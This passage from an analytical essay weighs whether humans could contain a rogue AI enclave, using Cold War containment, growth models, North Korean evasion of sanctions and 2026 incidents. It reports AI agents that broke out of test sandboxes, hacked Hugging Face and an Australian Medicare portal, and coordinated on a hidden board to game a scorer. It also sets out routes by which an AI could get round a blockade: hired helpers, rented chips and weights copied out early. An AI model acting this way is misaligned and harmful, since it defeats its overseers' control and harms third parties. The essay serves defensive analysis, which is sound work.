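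In Burtsev's model, exchanging discoveries gives the containing side an advantage unrelated to its size. Several organisations that do this can be self-amplifying as a group even when each has an *R* below 1. In his illustrative scenarios, three such organisations that share heavily take 2.8 years to get from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, while three that share little take 6.1 years. An enclave can't have such partners if the blockade works. But outsiders who share freely with one another may find it hard to keep their discoveries from the enclave, which makes the arithmetic about copying important.

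Burtsev chose these figures to show how the mechanisms differ, not to predict dates. With other values for *a*, the same transition takes anywhere from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months with very strong feedback. He adds that when *R* first rises above 1, the change may look like ordinary progress. Humans watching an enclave would therefore struggle to tell whether it was on the slow or the fast path, especially since they could count its buildings and power lines but couldn't see its software improving.

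They might have to decide while they were still unsure. Suppose their later chance of winning is 0.98 on the slow path and 0.1 on the fast path. With 10 per cent destruction, war now is the better choice if they put the chance of the fast path above about 34 per cent, or above 23 per cent if the AI keeps its 9 per cent in the meantime. In a METR forecasting exercise from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power would speed up 3-fold by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts are more than a year old, and they covered the whole industry, which is still buying chips, so a small enclave should be less likely to achieve that speed-up. Even so, the experts' 20 per cent is uncomfortably close to the 23 per cent above which war is the better choice in this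 example.

### Could an enclave outgrow everyone else?

An AI that could build its own robots, power plants and chips would no longer be limited to a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that led in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone. When all economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought argues that advanced AI could change this by letting a country use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would then produce more output.

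In its simple formula, output after time *t* is *Y*/(1 − *kYt*), where *Y* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so a large economy pulls further ahead. If an isolated enclave had a hundredth of the outside world's output and the same *k*, it would grow by less than 1 per cent while the outside world grew 10-fold. The enclave would need a *k* a hundred times higher to match the outside world's initial growth rate.

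Forethought then considers several objections. Countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others together. No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. Forethought is most convinced by the objection that countries behind the frontier can copy inventions instead of developing their own. It concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

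Most of this favours containment, since humans would be the large trading bloc and the enclave a small economy that can't make its own chips. But an enclave that was behind would benefit from copying human technology, as China and Japan benefited from copying in the twentieth century. Humans would have to prevent that, even though individual firms could make money by selling to the enclave.

If the enclave were ahead in AI, its small size might matter less. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in self-improvement, and that its secrets would be safe because no humans would know them. The exception, according to the commenter, is a country that the rest of the world attacks or places under a very strict embargo. Containment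 would have to maintain that embargo for as long as the enclave existed.

The whole argument is speculative, as Forethought says, and most economists don't expect advanced AI to accelerate growth very much. Forethought also discusses avoiding competition altogether by seizing resources that nobody owns, especially in space. A containment line around an enclave on the ground would not cover those resources.

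### A window the United States left unused

The United States also had a temporary advantage after the Second World War. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 1949, and many officials expected its lead to shrink from then on. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that preventive war had more support inside the government between 1949 and 1954 than later accounts had suggested. The historian Gentile traces the idea back to 1945 and finds that it became widespread and influenced military planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans believed strongly in never striking first.

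Officials who spoke more plainly got into trouble. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college for talking to a reporter about destroying the Soviet atomic programme. Even President Eisenhower wrote privately in 1953 that an endless nuclear confrontation might force the country to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best available moment. But by the end of 1954 his government had formally rejected preventive war.

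Morality was part of the reason, but a war also looked hard to win. In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army might have responded by occupying Western Europe. In the two-period example, suppose war offered a 0.5 chance of decisive victory and would destroy 30 per cent of each prize. Attacking would be worth only 0.7, while peace could be worth as much as 1.3, even to a country that expected to lose any later war.

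American leaders also used the time to build up their forces, as NSC-68 had recommended when it rejected preventive war. The United States quickly expanded its arsenal and tested a hydrogen device in 1952. It still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the end of the decade, so anyone who had started a war in 1950 because they expected that advantage to disappear soon would have been wrong about the timing.

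Contrary to the simplest version of the model, Soviet leaders could not use their new strength to demand most of the prize when the Soviet Union eventually caught up, because a later war would have destroyed nearly everything that either side wanted. If a war in the second period would destroy 90 per cent of the prize, fighting is worth at most 0.1 to the AI, and peace over the two periods could be worth at least 1.9 to humans however strong the AI becomes. But this protects humans only if the war would ruin the prize for both sides. If a plague or a collapse of farming left the AI's machines running, the AI would lose much less than humans would, so it could gain more by threatening war.

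Several of the American reasons for waiting would be weaker against a small enclave. An air strike on a few data centres would kill far fewer people than atomic attacks on seventy cities, and the enclave would have no army next to a vulnerable ally. The enclave looks more like the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Israel destroyed it in a single raid to prevent a shift in power that it thought it could not reverse later. Governments might therefore strike an enclave even though they contained the Soviet Union.

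The Iraqi case also casts doubt on the assumption that war now settles both periods. Iraq responded to the strike by starting a larger, secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after it had lost a different war ten years later. A strike on an AI that had copied itself elsewhere might achieve as little. Waiting would also be dangerous, because the enclave that improved 60-fold a year would have drawn level in a little over two years, while American officials debated preventive war for nine before formally rejecting it.

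## Could human institutions respond fast enough?

An AI whose power grew slowly could still act quickly. Even if its computing power had barely changed in a year, it might break into an electricity company's network overnight, before any government had met to discuss it. The growth of an AI's power affects how long containment could last, but the time people have to decide what to do in a crisis depends on how quickly the AI acts. Cold War leaders sometimes had days for such decisions and sometimes only minutes.

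### From thirteen days to a few minutes

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week before announcing that they had found Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of the advisers at first favoured an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act in the first 24 hours. An air strike would have been even riskier than he knew, because it might have led to an invasion, and Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against one.

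During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two governments travelled dangerously slowly. A letter that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took almost twelve hours to reach Washington. Two days later he had Moscow radio broadcast his agreement to remove the missiles, because the diplomatic route might take too long. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals that would carry messages faster. They chose text over speech so that each side could translate and read a message carefully before answering. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the war.

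Missile warnings left officials far less time. A missile launched from the United States could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive sooner. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled one American launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, but they would have had only a few minutes to decide.

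### Forces that could wait

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had worked on this problem in a 1959 article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He argued that deterrence depended on what a country would have left after a surprise attack, though many people assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. If a country kept its bombers at a few known bases, an enemy might destroy them on the ground, so the government would be tempted to launch them at the first warning, even if it was false.

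Albert Wohlstetter wrote that a retaliatory force had to be cheap enough to keep running for years and able to survive the first attack. Surviving leaders then had to decide whether to retaliate and get the order to the crews, who had to reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy their targets. A country with such a force could wait hours or days before replying, so it wouldn't have to act on a doubtful warning.

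The superpowers put missiles in hardened silos and submarines partly for this reason. They also tried to ensure that someone could still order their use after an attack. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could pass launch authority to a crew in a deep bunker if the leadership had been destroyed. Advance permission lets leaders wait, but it also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Survivable forces did not remove all the pressure to hurry. Most Soviet warheads in 1983 were still in silos whose locations the Americans knew, and both countries kept plans for firing silo-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them.

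The equivalent of a missile submarine against a rogue AI would be anything that still worked after a fast attack and that the AI could not reach through a network. Electricity companies would need equipment that staff could run by hand, and hospitals would need copies of patient records on disconnected machines. Governments would need deputies who could act if ministers couldn't be reached, and a way to confirm orders that the AI couldn't forge. The AI might imitate a minister's voice by phone, so some orders might have to go by courier. To respond, humans would also need a way to act against the enclave that the AI couldn't disable, such as switches on its power lines that engineers could open by hand.

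A British government department had to use a modest version of this approach in late November 2026, after an attack on its computers. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of parliament that AI had enabled the attack, according to ASPI's *Anthropic cracks quantum-safe maths — in theory* (2026), a news digest from an Australian research institute. The department's systems went offline on a Friday, and benefit and pension claimants still couldn't use them three days later. But according to Deschide.md's *Atacul cibernetic de la Departamentul Muncă și Pensii din Marea Britanie*, the department kept making regular payments, moved 600 civil servants to its telephone lines and let new claimants backdate their claims. Investigators could therefore take days over their work, although claimants reported anxiety and lost sleep. An attack that also stopped the payments would have been much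 harder to wait out. Nobody had identified the attackers, and there was no sign that a rogue AI was responsible.

Waiting is safest when people can repair the damage later, for example by restoring a computer from a backup. That remedy doesn't help someone who has caught an engineered disease. Waiting also gives the AI time to plan or copy itself. If it thinks ten times as fast as people do, as Amodei supposes of his "country of geniuses", each copy could do 130 days' worth of human thinking during a thirteen-day crisis.

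### How long people took in 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI was researching spending on medicines. An Australian health agency refused it some data, so the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health system, and opened non-public files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the statistics were aggregated and the government believes the agent saw no personal data.

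OpenAI found the intrusion in August, while reviewing past activity, and reported it on 10 September to an email address meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 18 June (19 June in Australia) to OpenAI's record of it | about 54 days |
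| From that record to OpenAI's email | 29 days |
| From the email to the first time government staff saw it | almost 36 hours |
| From the email to confirmation of the security flaw | 5 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

*The last three intervals overlap.*

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, and about 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent the email. The agent's speed explains very little of this delay. OpenAI had run its agents billions of times in training and tests, and it found this case only when it went back through the records. That spring, its staff also took weeks to notice that models were trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). A rogue AI with a reason to hide might go unnoticed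 for even longer. Backups would then offer less protection, because an organisation that takes 54 days to find an intruder needs copies made before the intruder got in.

OpenAI then began watching its models as they worked. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that staff could now stop training if a model misused the internet (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). Kwon also said the new monitoring let the company report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae.

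An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in training got its first reply from the outside internet at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) takes these times from OpenAI's report. An automatic stop failed to end the run, which left staff unsure whether they needed to intervene. They stopped it by hand at 12:34. Detection now took minutes instead of weeks, but staff still took about two and a half hours to act.

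Human institutions might often respond fast enough. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI tested its new monitoring on the records of its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test. It also owned the machines and could read the agents' records. A government watching an enclave would have neither of those two advantages.

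An Australian government advisory warns that advanced AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. At that speed, the five days Services Australia, which runs the portal, took to confirm its flaw would be too long. The advisory tells agencies to fix long-neglected security basics and says they can protect themselves without buying the most advanced AI. This resembles Wohlstetter's advice, since a system with fewer weaknesses depends less on someone reacting in time.

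Changing the law takes longer still. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. But according to *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026), the published review only recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines and sets no start date, so almost five months after the breach companies still had no new deadline.

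### Letting machines answer

Governments could save time by letting computers respond without waiting for a person, but a false alarm would then set off the response too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rogue AI makes a serious attack once in ten years, and that a warning system always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over ten years there would be between three and four false alarms for one real attack, so nearly four alarms in five would be false. If people spent an hour checking each alarm and rejected nine-tenths of the false ones, only about a quarter of the remaining alarms would be false. That would justify the delay unless an attack did most of its damage within the hour.

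A false alarm matters much less if the response is easy to reverse. In May 2010, automated trading programs helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Automatically disconnecting a network or stopping a training run could similarly give people time to think. But an AI that knew what triggered a disconnection could deliberately set off the alarm to cut a hospital off from its records. Automatically bombing a data centre would be far more dangerous, because nobody could undo it.

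During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States planned a response that would have been a mistake to automate. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down an American spy plane. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought one down and killed the pilot, but Kennedy held off. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, so the reprisal would have been a response to a decision Khrushchev never made.

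Automation on both sides could turn a small error into a war. If humans' computers disconnected part of an enclave after a false alarm, the enclave's defences might classify this as the start of an attack and retaliate within seconds. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two adversaries in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to start a fire that would kill both, but each can make an accidental fire more likely. Kluth concludes that people should always stay involved in decisions and make them no faster than human speed. Governments can impose that rule on their own systems but not on a rogue AI, so they could safely follow it only if they could survive whatever the AI did first.

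Other countries could also become involved. After the Medicare breach, The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) pointed out that AI systems could cause hostile acts without a political decision. A system that automatically retaliated against the country an intrusion came from might have treated the breach as an American attack on Australia.

### What still takes months

An AI that thinks quickly can't necessarily build quickly. Making an advanced chip takes about three months even when the factory already exists, and a new factory takes years. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had set up its first large data centre in 122 days. That was exceptionally fast and depended on an existing building. An AI might plan such work better than people do, but concrete still has to set and drivers have to deliver the equipment. Governments could therefore spend a week deciding how to respond to an enclave's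 half-built power station without losing much.

At the growth rates discussed earlier, the enclave would also gain little while a government deliberated. Even the enclave that improved its software 60-fold a year would gain only about 8 per cent on the outside world during thirteen days of talks. A government could therefore have time to deal with the enclave's growth but still be too slow to stop its next cyberattack.

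Speed matters most in cyber operations, persuasion and planning, where an AI can do much of the work without moving physical objects. It could hold private conversations with thousands of officials at once, although they would still need days or weeks to sign contracts or change policies. It could also prepare replies to every option a cabinet was considering before the ministers finished meeting.

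The argument from slow construction is weakest when the AI can take over something people have already built. It could rent or hijack existing computers in hours, so its hardware could grow almost as fast as it could act. It could also spend months preparing attacks and launch them all in the same minute. Satellites might show a new building at the enclave, but they wouldn't show stolen passwords for a data centre on another continent. Governments would need to decide beforehand who could disconnect such a data centre, because the AI might already be using it by the time they met to discuss it.

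## Could an enclave be cut off if it can act through networks?

Defenders can disconnect a hijacked data centre only after they notice the hijacking. Containment in Europe and Korea relied on guarded lines that made a crossing obvious. But when an adversary enters a company's accounts or another country's servers through a network, there may be nothing to photograph and no guards to stop it. North Korea guards its land border more closely than almost any other country, yet its hackers and remote workers operate all over the world.

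### Thefts from behind a closed border

After closing its borders in January 2020, North Korea built hundreds of kilometres of fencing along the Chinese frontier and ordered guards to shoot people who came near. The number of North Koreans reaching the South fell from more than 1,000 in 2019 to 63 in 2021. The border was still closed to nearly all travellers in March 2022, when North Korean hackers stole about $600 million from Ronin, a network that handled payments for an online game.

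The thefts then grew. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the trading platform Bybit on or about 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Within days they had converted some of it into other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses, which work roughly like account numbers. Help Net Security's *Crypto theft in 2025* (2025) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put North Korea's total thefts for 2025 at $2.02 billion, 51 per cent more than in 2024.

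In late October 2026, hackers stole four times as much from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, as had been stolen from Bybit. TRM Labs, another tracing company, puts the loss at about $6.36 billion in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, and says most of it left the exchange in about 20 minutes. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the Secret Service attributed the theft to the same North Korean group as the Bybit theft.

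TRM Labs attributes $12.8 billion in stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026 up to 30 October. Its total for the years before 2026 is therefore $5.4 billion, while Chainalysis puts the total up to 2025 at $6.75 billion. The companies evidently attribute thefts differently, and both sell tracing services, so neither has a reason to understate the problem. But they agree that North Korea was responsible for well over four-fifths of the cryptocurrency hackers stole worldwide in 2026.

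The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* compares the Binance theft to nearly 20 per cent of North Korea's annual economic output, and cites experts who think the group responsible may have only a dozen or so members. About $3.6 billion of the money escaped freezing, roughly seven times what China paid for North Korean goods in the first ten months of 2026. The bans on coal and textiles had cut an income that depended on ships and lorries, and the hackers replaced it without sending anything through customs.

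Issuers of digital coins and the security council of one blockchain network froze nearly $2.7 billion of the Binance money, about 42 per cent of the total, according to TRM Labs. An issuer is a private company that promises to exchange its coins for dollars and can freeze stolen ones. The hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer, so nobody could freeze them. By 12 November the Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

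### Hired under false names

North Korea also earns wages through the network. For years it has placed computer specialists in foreign technology and cryptocurrency firms under false identities, and their salaries go to the government. Fortune (2025) reports that some used AI to pretend to be working from countries such as the United States, then used what they learned inside the companies to cause large breaches. The United Nations panel of experts, in its last report before Russia ended the panel's mandate, cited an estimate that this work brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year.

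The workers need local helpers. Recruiters approach people on freelance job sites and offer them 20 per cent of the earnings for the use of their verified accounts or identities, according to DL News. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for keeping employers' laptops in her home so that North Korean workers appeared to be in the United States. The Justice Department said the scheme involved more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million.

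As far as the employer could tell, no one had crossed a border. It had hired a person with an American name and sent a laptop to an American address. The employer's identity check was the closest thing to a border, and the helper had got the worker through it.

An AI enclave could do the same without having to house, feed or watch any workers, and could apply for as many jobs as its chips could handle. Employers might insist on meeting new staff in person, but that would be expensive, and the enclave could pay people to attend the meetings.

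Containing such an enclave would therefore depend on many ordinary decisions, such as whether a bank releases a payment or a cloud company accepts a new customer. Most of the people making these decisions would be private employees who did not know they were helping to contain anything. Any of them might be fooled, and a government might not find out for months.

### From threats to constant contact

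The United States first tried to deter attacks through networks by threatening to respond. In November 2014 hackers destroyed data at the film company Sony Pictures. The American government blamed North Korea, promised a proportionate response and imposed new sanctions. North Korean hackers later stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and, according to the American and British governments, released a program in 2017 that disrupted British hospitals. The threat of war may have deterred North Korea from invading, but it was hard to believe that the United States would go to war over an attack like the one on Sony.

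Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars of cyber conflict, argued in 2017 that deterrence was the wrong strategy for cyberspace. Networks keep adversaries in constant contact. Each intrusion is too small to justify a war, but a long series can transfer a great deal of money, technology or influence. A country that waits for an attack big enough to punish will lose a little every day. Governments also prefer to keep their own hacking abilities secret, which makes them difficult to use as threats.

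In 2018 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, adopted a policy called persistent engagement. Its teams visit allied countries by invitation to look for intruders, and publish the hostile software they find so that companies can block it. They also interfere with attackers' systems. American officials told reporters that during the November 2018 elections the command had cut off internet access for a Russian company that spread political propaganda. The United States continued to threaten retaliation for cyberattacks as serious as an armed assault.

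It is hard to tell how well this has worked. North Korean thefts have grown enormously since 2018, but protecting cryptocurrency exchanges was never the policy's main purpose, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. The effects of individual operations often don't last. In 2020 Cyber Command and Microsoft separately disrupted Trickbot, a criminal network of hijacked computers, but its operators were soon using it again.

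Something like persistent engagement seems unavoidable against an AI enclave, because if the enclave attempted thousands of small intrusions a day, treating each one as a cause for war would be absurd. But the policy would mean permanent low-level fighting, and Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, has warned that it could provoke opponents instead of calming them. An enclave that already expected humans to destroy it would have trouble distinguishing an operation to stop a theft from the start of an attack.

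### What AI agents did across boundaries in 2026

AI agents have crossed network boundaries too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of a customer's application at a third company, Modal, which gave them a base for further attacks.

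Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

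OpenAI's staff were slow to recognise what was happening. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand its significance. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents had made a new one by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

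Less than a week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

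AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the models' safeguards, so this was not an escape. Its staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and have found no resulting real-world harm. They warn that the cases are few and the conditions were unusual, and that they can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

Neither group of agents had anything like an enclave. They ran on computers that their testers owned or controlled. METR found that activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. OpenAI later stopped the remaining tests and quarantined the weights of the model most responsible. The agents had not become a lasting independent power, and they were still trying to score well on tasks that humans had set.

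*The 'War Games' Problem*, an article by a technology law scholar in Homeland Security News Wire, objects even to saying that such agents "go rogue". It argues that software will try every route to its goal if its makers don't specify what it may do, and that the companies could have prevented the attacks. This fits the British case fairly well, since AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. It is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had tried to impose limits, and some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

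The British tests also suggest that even a blockade that caught every intruder would still have to find whatever the intruders had left behind. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so they could carry on the work after the first agent's run had ended.

### What an embargo could still withhold

An AI that can send messages anywhere still needs machines and electricity, which have to come from somewhere. The Cold War precedent for restricting supplies is CoCom, a Paris-based committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 until 1994. It operated without a treaty and had 17 members by the end. The members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each government made its own exporters apply for licences.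 A government that wanted to sell something on the lists had to ask the committee, and any other member could block the sale.

CoCom slowed the Soviet Union down without cutting it off. Soviet engineers copied what they could not buy, including a family of IBM computers, but the country's computer industry stayed years behind, though central planning probably caused some of that delay. The controls also depended on every member enforcing them. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian firm supplied the control equipment, and the other members found out only years later.

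An embargo on AI chips starts from a stronger position than the embargo on the Soviet Union did. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, use them to make nearly all of those chips. An enclave of four or five data centres could not build even the inferior computers that the Soviet Union made for itself. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. But China has thousands of importers and a long coastline. An enclave would be much easier to search, because soldiers could inspect every lorry that approached a known building.

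If humans refused to supply spare parts, an enclave's existing machines would wear out slowly. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained a model on 16,384 processors for 54 days and traced about 200 interruptions to faulty processors or their memory. If every such fault had destroyed a processor, Meta would have been losing about 8 per cent a year. An enclave losing processors at that rate would still have half of them after eight years. Many faults go away after a restart, so the decline might be even slower, at least until the machines grew old. The fast-improving enclave in the earlier example would have caught up with the outside world long before then.

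Electricity is a faster means of pressure, though how fast depends on the fuel.

| What humans stop delivering | When the enclave would run short |
|---|---|
| Gas to a power station | Within hours or days |
| Diesel for backup generators | One to three days |
| Coal | One to three months |
| Nuclear fuel | One to two years |
| Spare processors | Several years |

*Rough figures for typical equipment, assuming the enclave has no unusual reserves.*

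Stopping the enclave's fuel would shut it down, which would be rollback, though slower than bombing. A government that wanted only to contain the enclave would let the existing supply continue but refuse any increase. Both sides could check this limit with a meter on the power line or gas pipe. The enclave could add power without fuel deliveries by building solar panels, but a site using 100 megawatts would need batteries and about ten square kilometres of panels, which would be visible in satellite images.

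Neither embargo would stop the enclave from using chips it didn't own. Chinese companies have rented time on chips in other countries that American rules kept them from importing. If an advanced chip cost $2 an hour to rent, an enclave with the $2.4 billion that the Binance hackers still held in late October could rent about 137,000 chips for a year. A chip embargo would therefore work only if humans could also keep the enclave short of money, or if cloud companies could tell who their customers really were. In January 2024 the American government proposed a rule that would make cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. An enclave might get past such checks by hiring helpers like North Korea's.

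### Disconnecting the enclave

Humans could go further and cut the enclave's communications. Gruetzemacher lists five things a rogue AI would depend on to operate around the world, ordered roughly by how much humans would harm themselves by shutting each one down: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity.

If the enclave occupied only a few known buildings, engineers would have to find and cut every cable, including any that the AI had added, and block satellite and radio links. Guards would have to search everyone who went in or out for storage devices. If the enclave had human staff or allies, one hidden satellite dish could undo much of this, so the guards would have to keep looking for as long as the enclave existed.

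North Korea has lost its internet connection several times. In December 2014, soon after the attack on Sony, the whole country went offline for more than nine hours, and nobody has confirmed why. In early 2022, an American hacker working alone repeatedly knocked most of its websites offline. The Ronin theft followed about two months later. Many North Korean hackers work from China and other countries, so cutting North Korea's connection does little to stop them. It also does little harm to ordinary North Koreans, who are almost all forbidden to use the internet.

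Few other places could be disconnected with so little harm. If the enclave occupied commercial data centres, businesses and public services might still be using machines in the same buildings. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, phone apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day. If the enclave were a small country, its whole population would be cut off too. Tonga, a Pacific nation of about 100,000 people, lost its only international cable in a volcanic eruption in January 2022 and relied on limited satellite links for more than five weeks until the cable was repaired. Many families had trouble receiving money from relatives abroad. An AI that foresaw a blockade would therefore have good reason to keep hosting other people's hospital records and payment systems, perhaps for free.

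Gruetzemacher thinks an incident confined to two or three data centres is unlikely, because an AI that had spread beyond one site would probably be in many places already. Governments would then have to jump from isolating one building to shutting down whole regions of cloud computing or large parts of the network. He cites Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, who describes a complete shutdown of the global network as particularly difficult. Partial shutdowns would disrupt the AI but probably not stop it from spreading.

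### Copies made before the blockade

Even a perfect blockade of the AI's data centres would not contain it if a copy of its weights had already reached another country. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could send that in about 13 minutes. The same file would also fit on a memory card.

A copy of the AI would do nothing until somebody ran it. A very large model needs a group of expensive processors to run at a useful speed, and a new enclave would need thousands of them. Governments could hardly search every storage device in the world, but they might be able to keep track of most large computing sites. Unlike surrounding an enclave, this policy would extend containment to the world's supply of advanced computing, nearly all of which belongs to people who have done nothing wrong.

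Gruetzemacher also considers restoring electricity but leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected indefinitely. A hidden AI would probably stay quiet in the meantime, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Replacing all the computers and network equipment would remove nearly all doubt, but he thinks people probably wouldn't attempt it unless the AI had already done damage that threatened human survival.

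He describes a short period just after an AI escapes when it still depends on machines that humans can identify and has not yet set up others. Cutting it off would be most effective then. But OpenAI's agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and the alert that led the company to investigate came 11 days later.

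## Could a truce last without shared human interests?

If a rogue AI had copies that nobody could find, humans could never be certain they had destroyed it, and a truce would look more attractive. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a kind of truce for four decades, although each government hoped the other's system would fail. But both had cities and people to lose, needed clean air and farmland, and knew the same conventions about borders, embassies and prisoners of war. An AI might share few of these interests and conventions with humans.

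### What the superpowers had in common

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin built their theory of arms control on such common interests. They wrote that America's military relation with potential enemies was "not one of pure conflict and opposition", in a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). Enemies could share three aims: avoiding a war that neither wanted, making the arms competition cheaper and less dangerous, and limiting the violence if war came anyway. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that this sounded strange at the time. Most supporters of disarmament thought that the political quarrel had to ease first, or that disarming would ease it. Schelling and Halperin thought enemies could cooperate over the weapons themselves while the quarrel went on.

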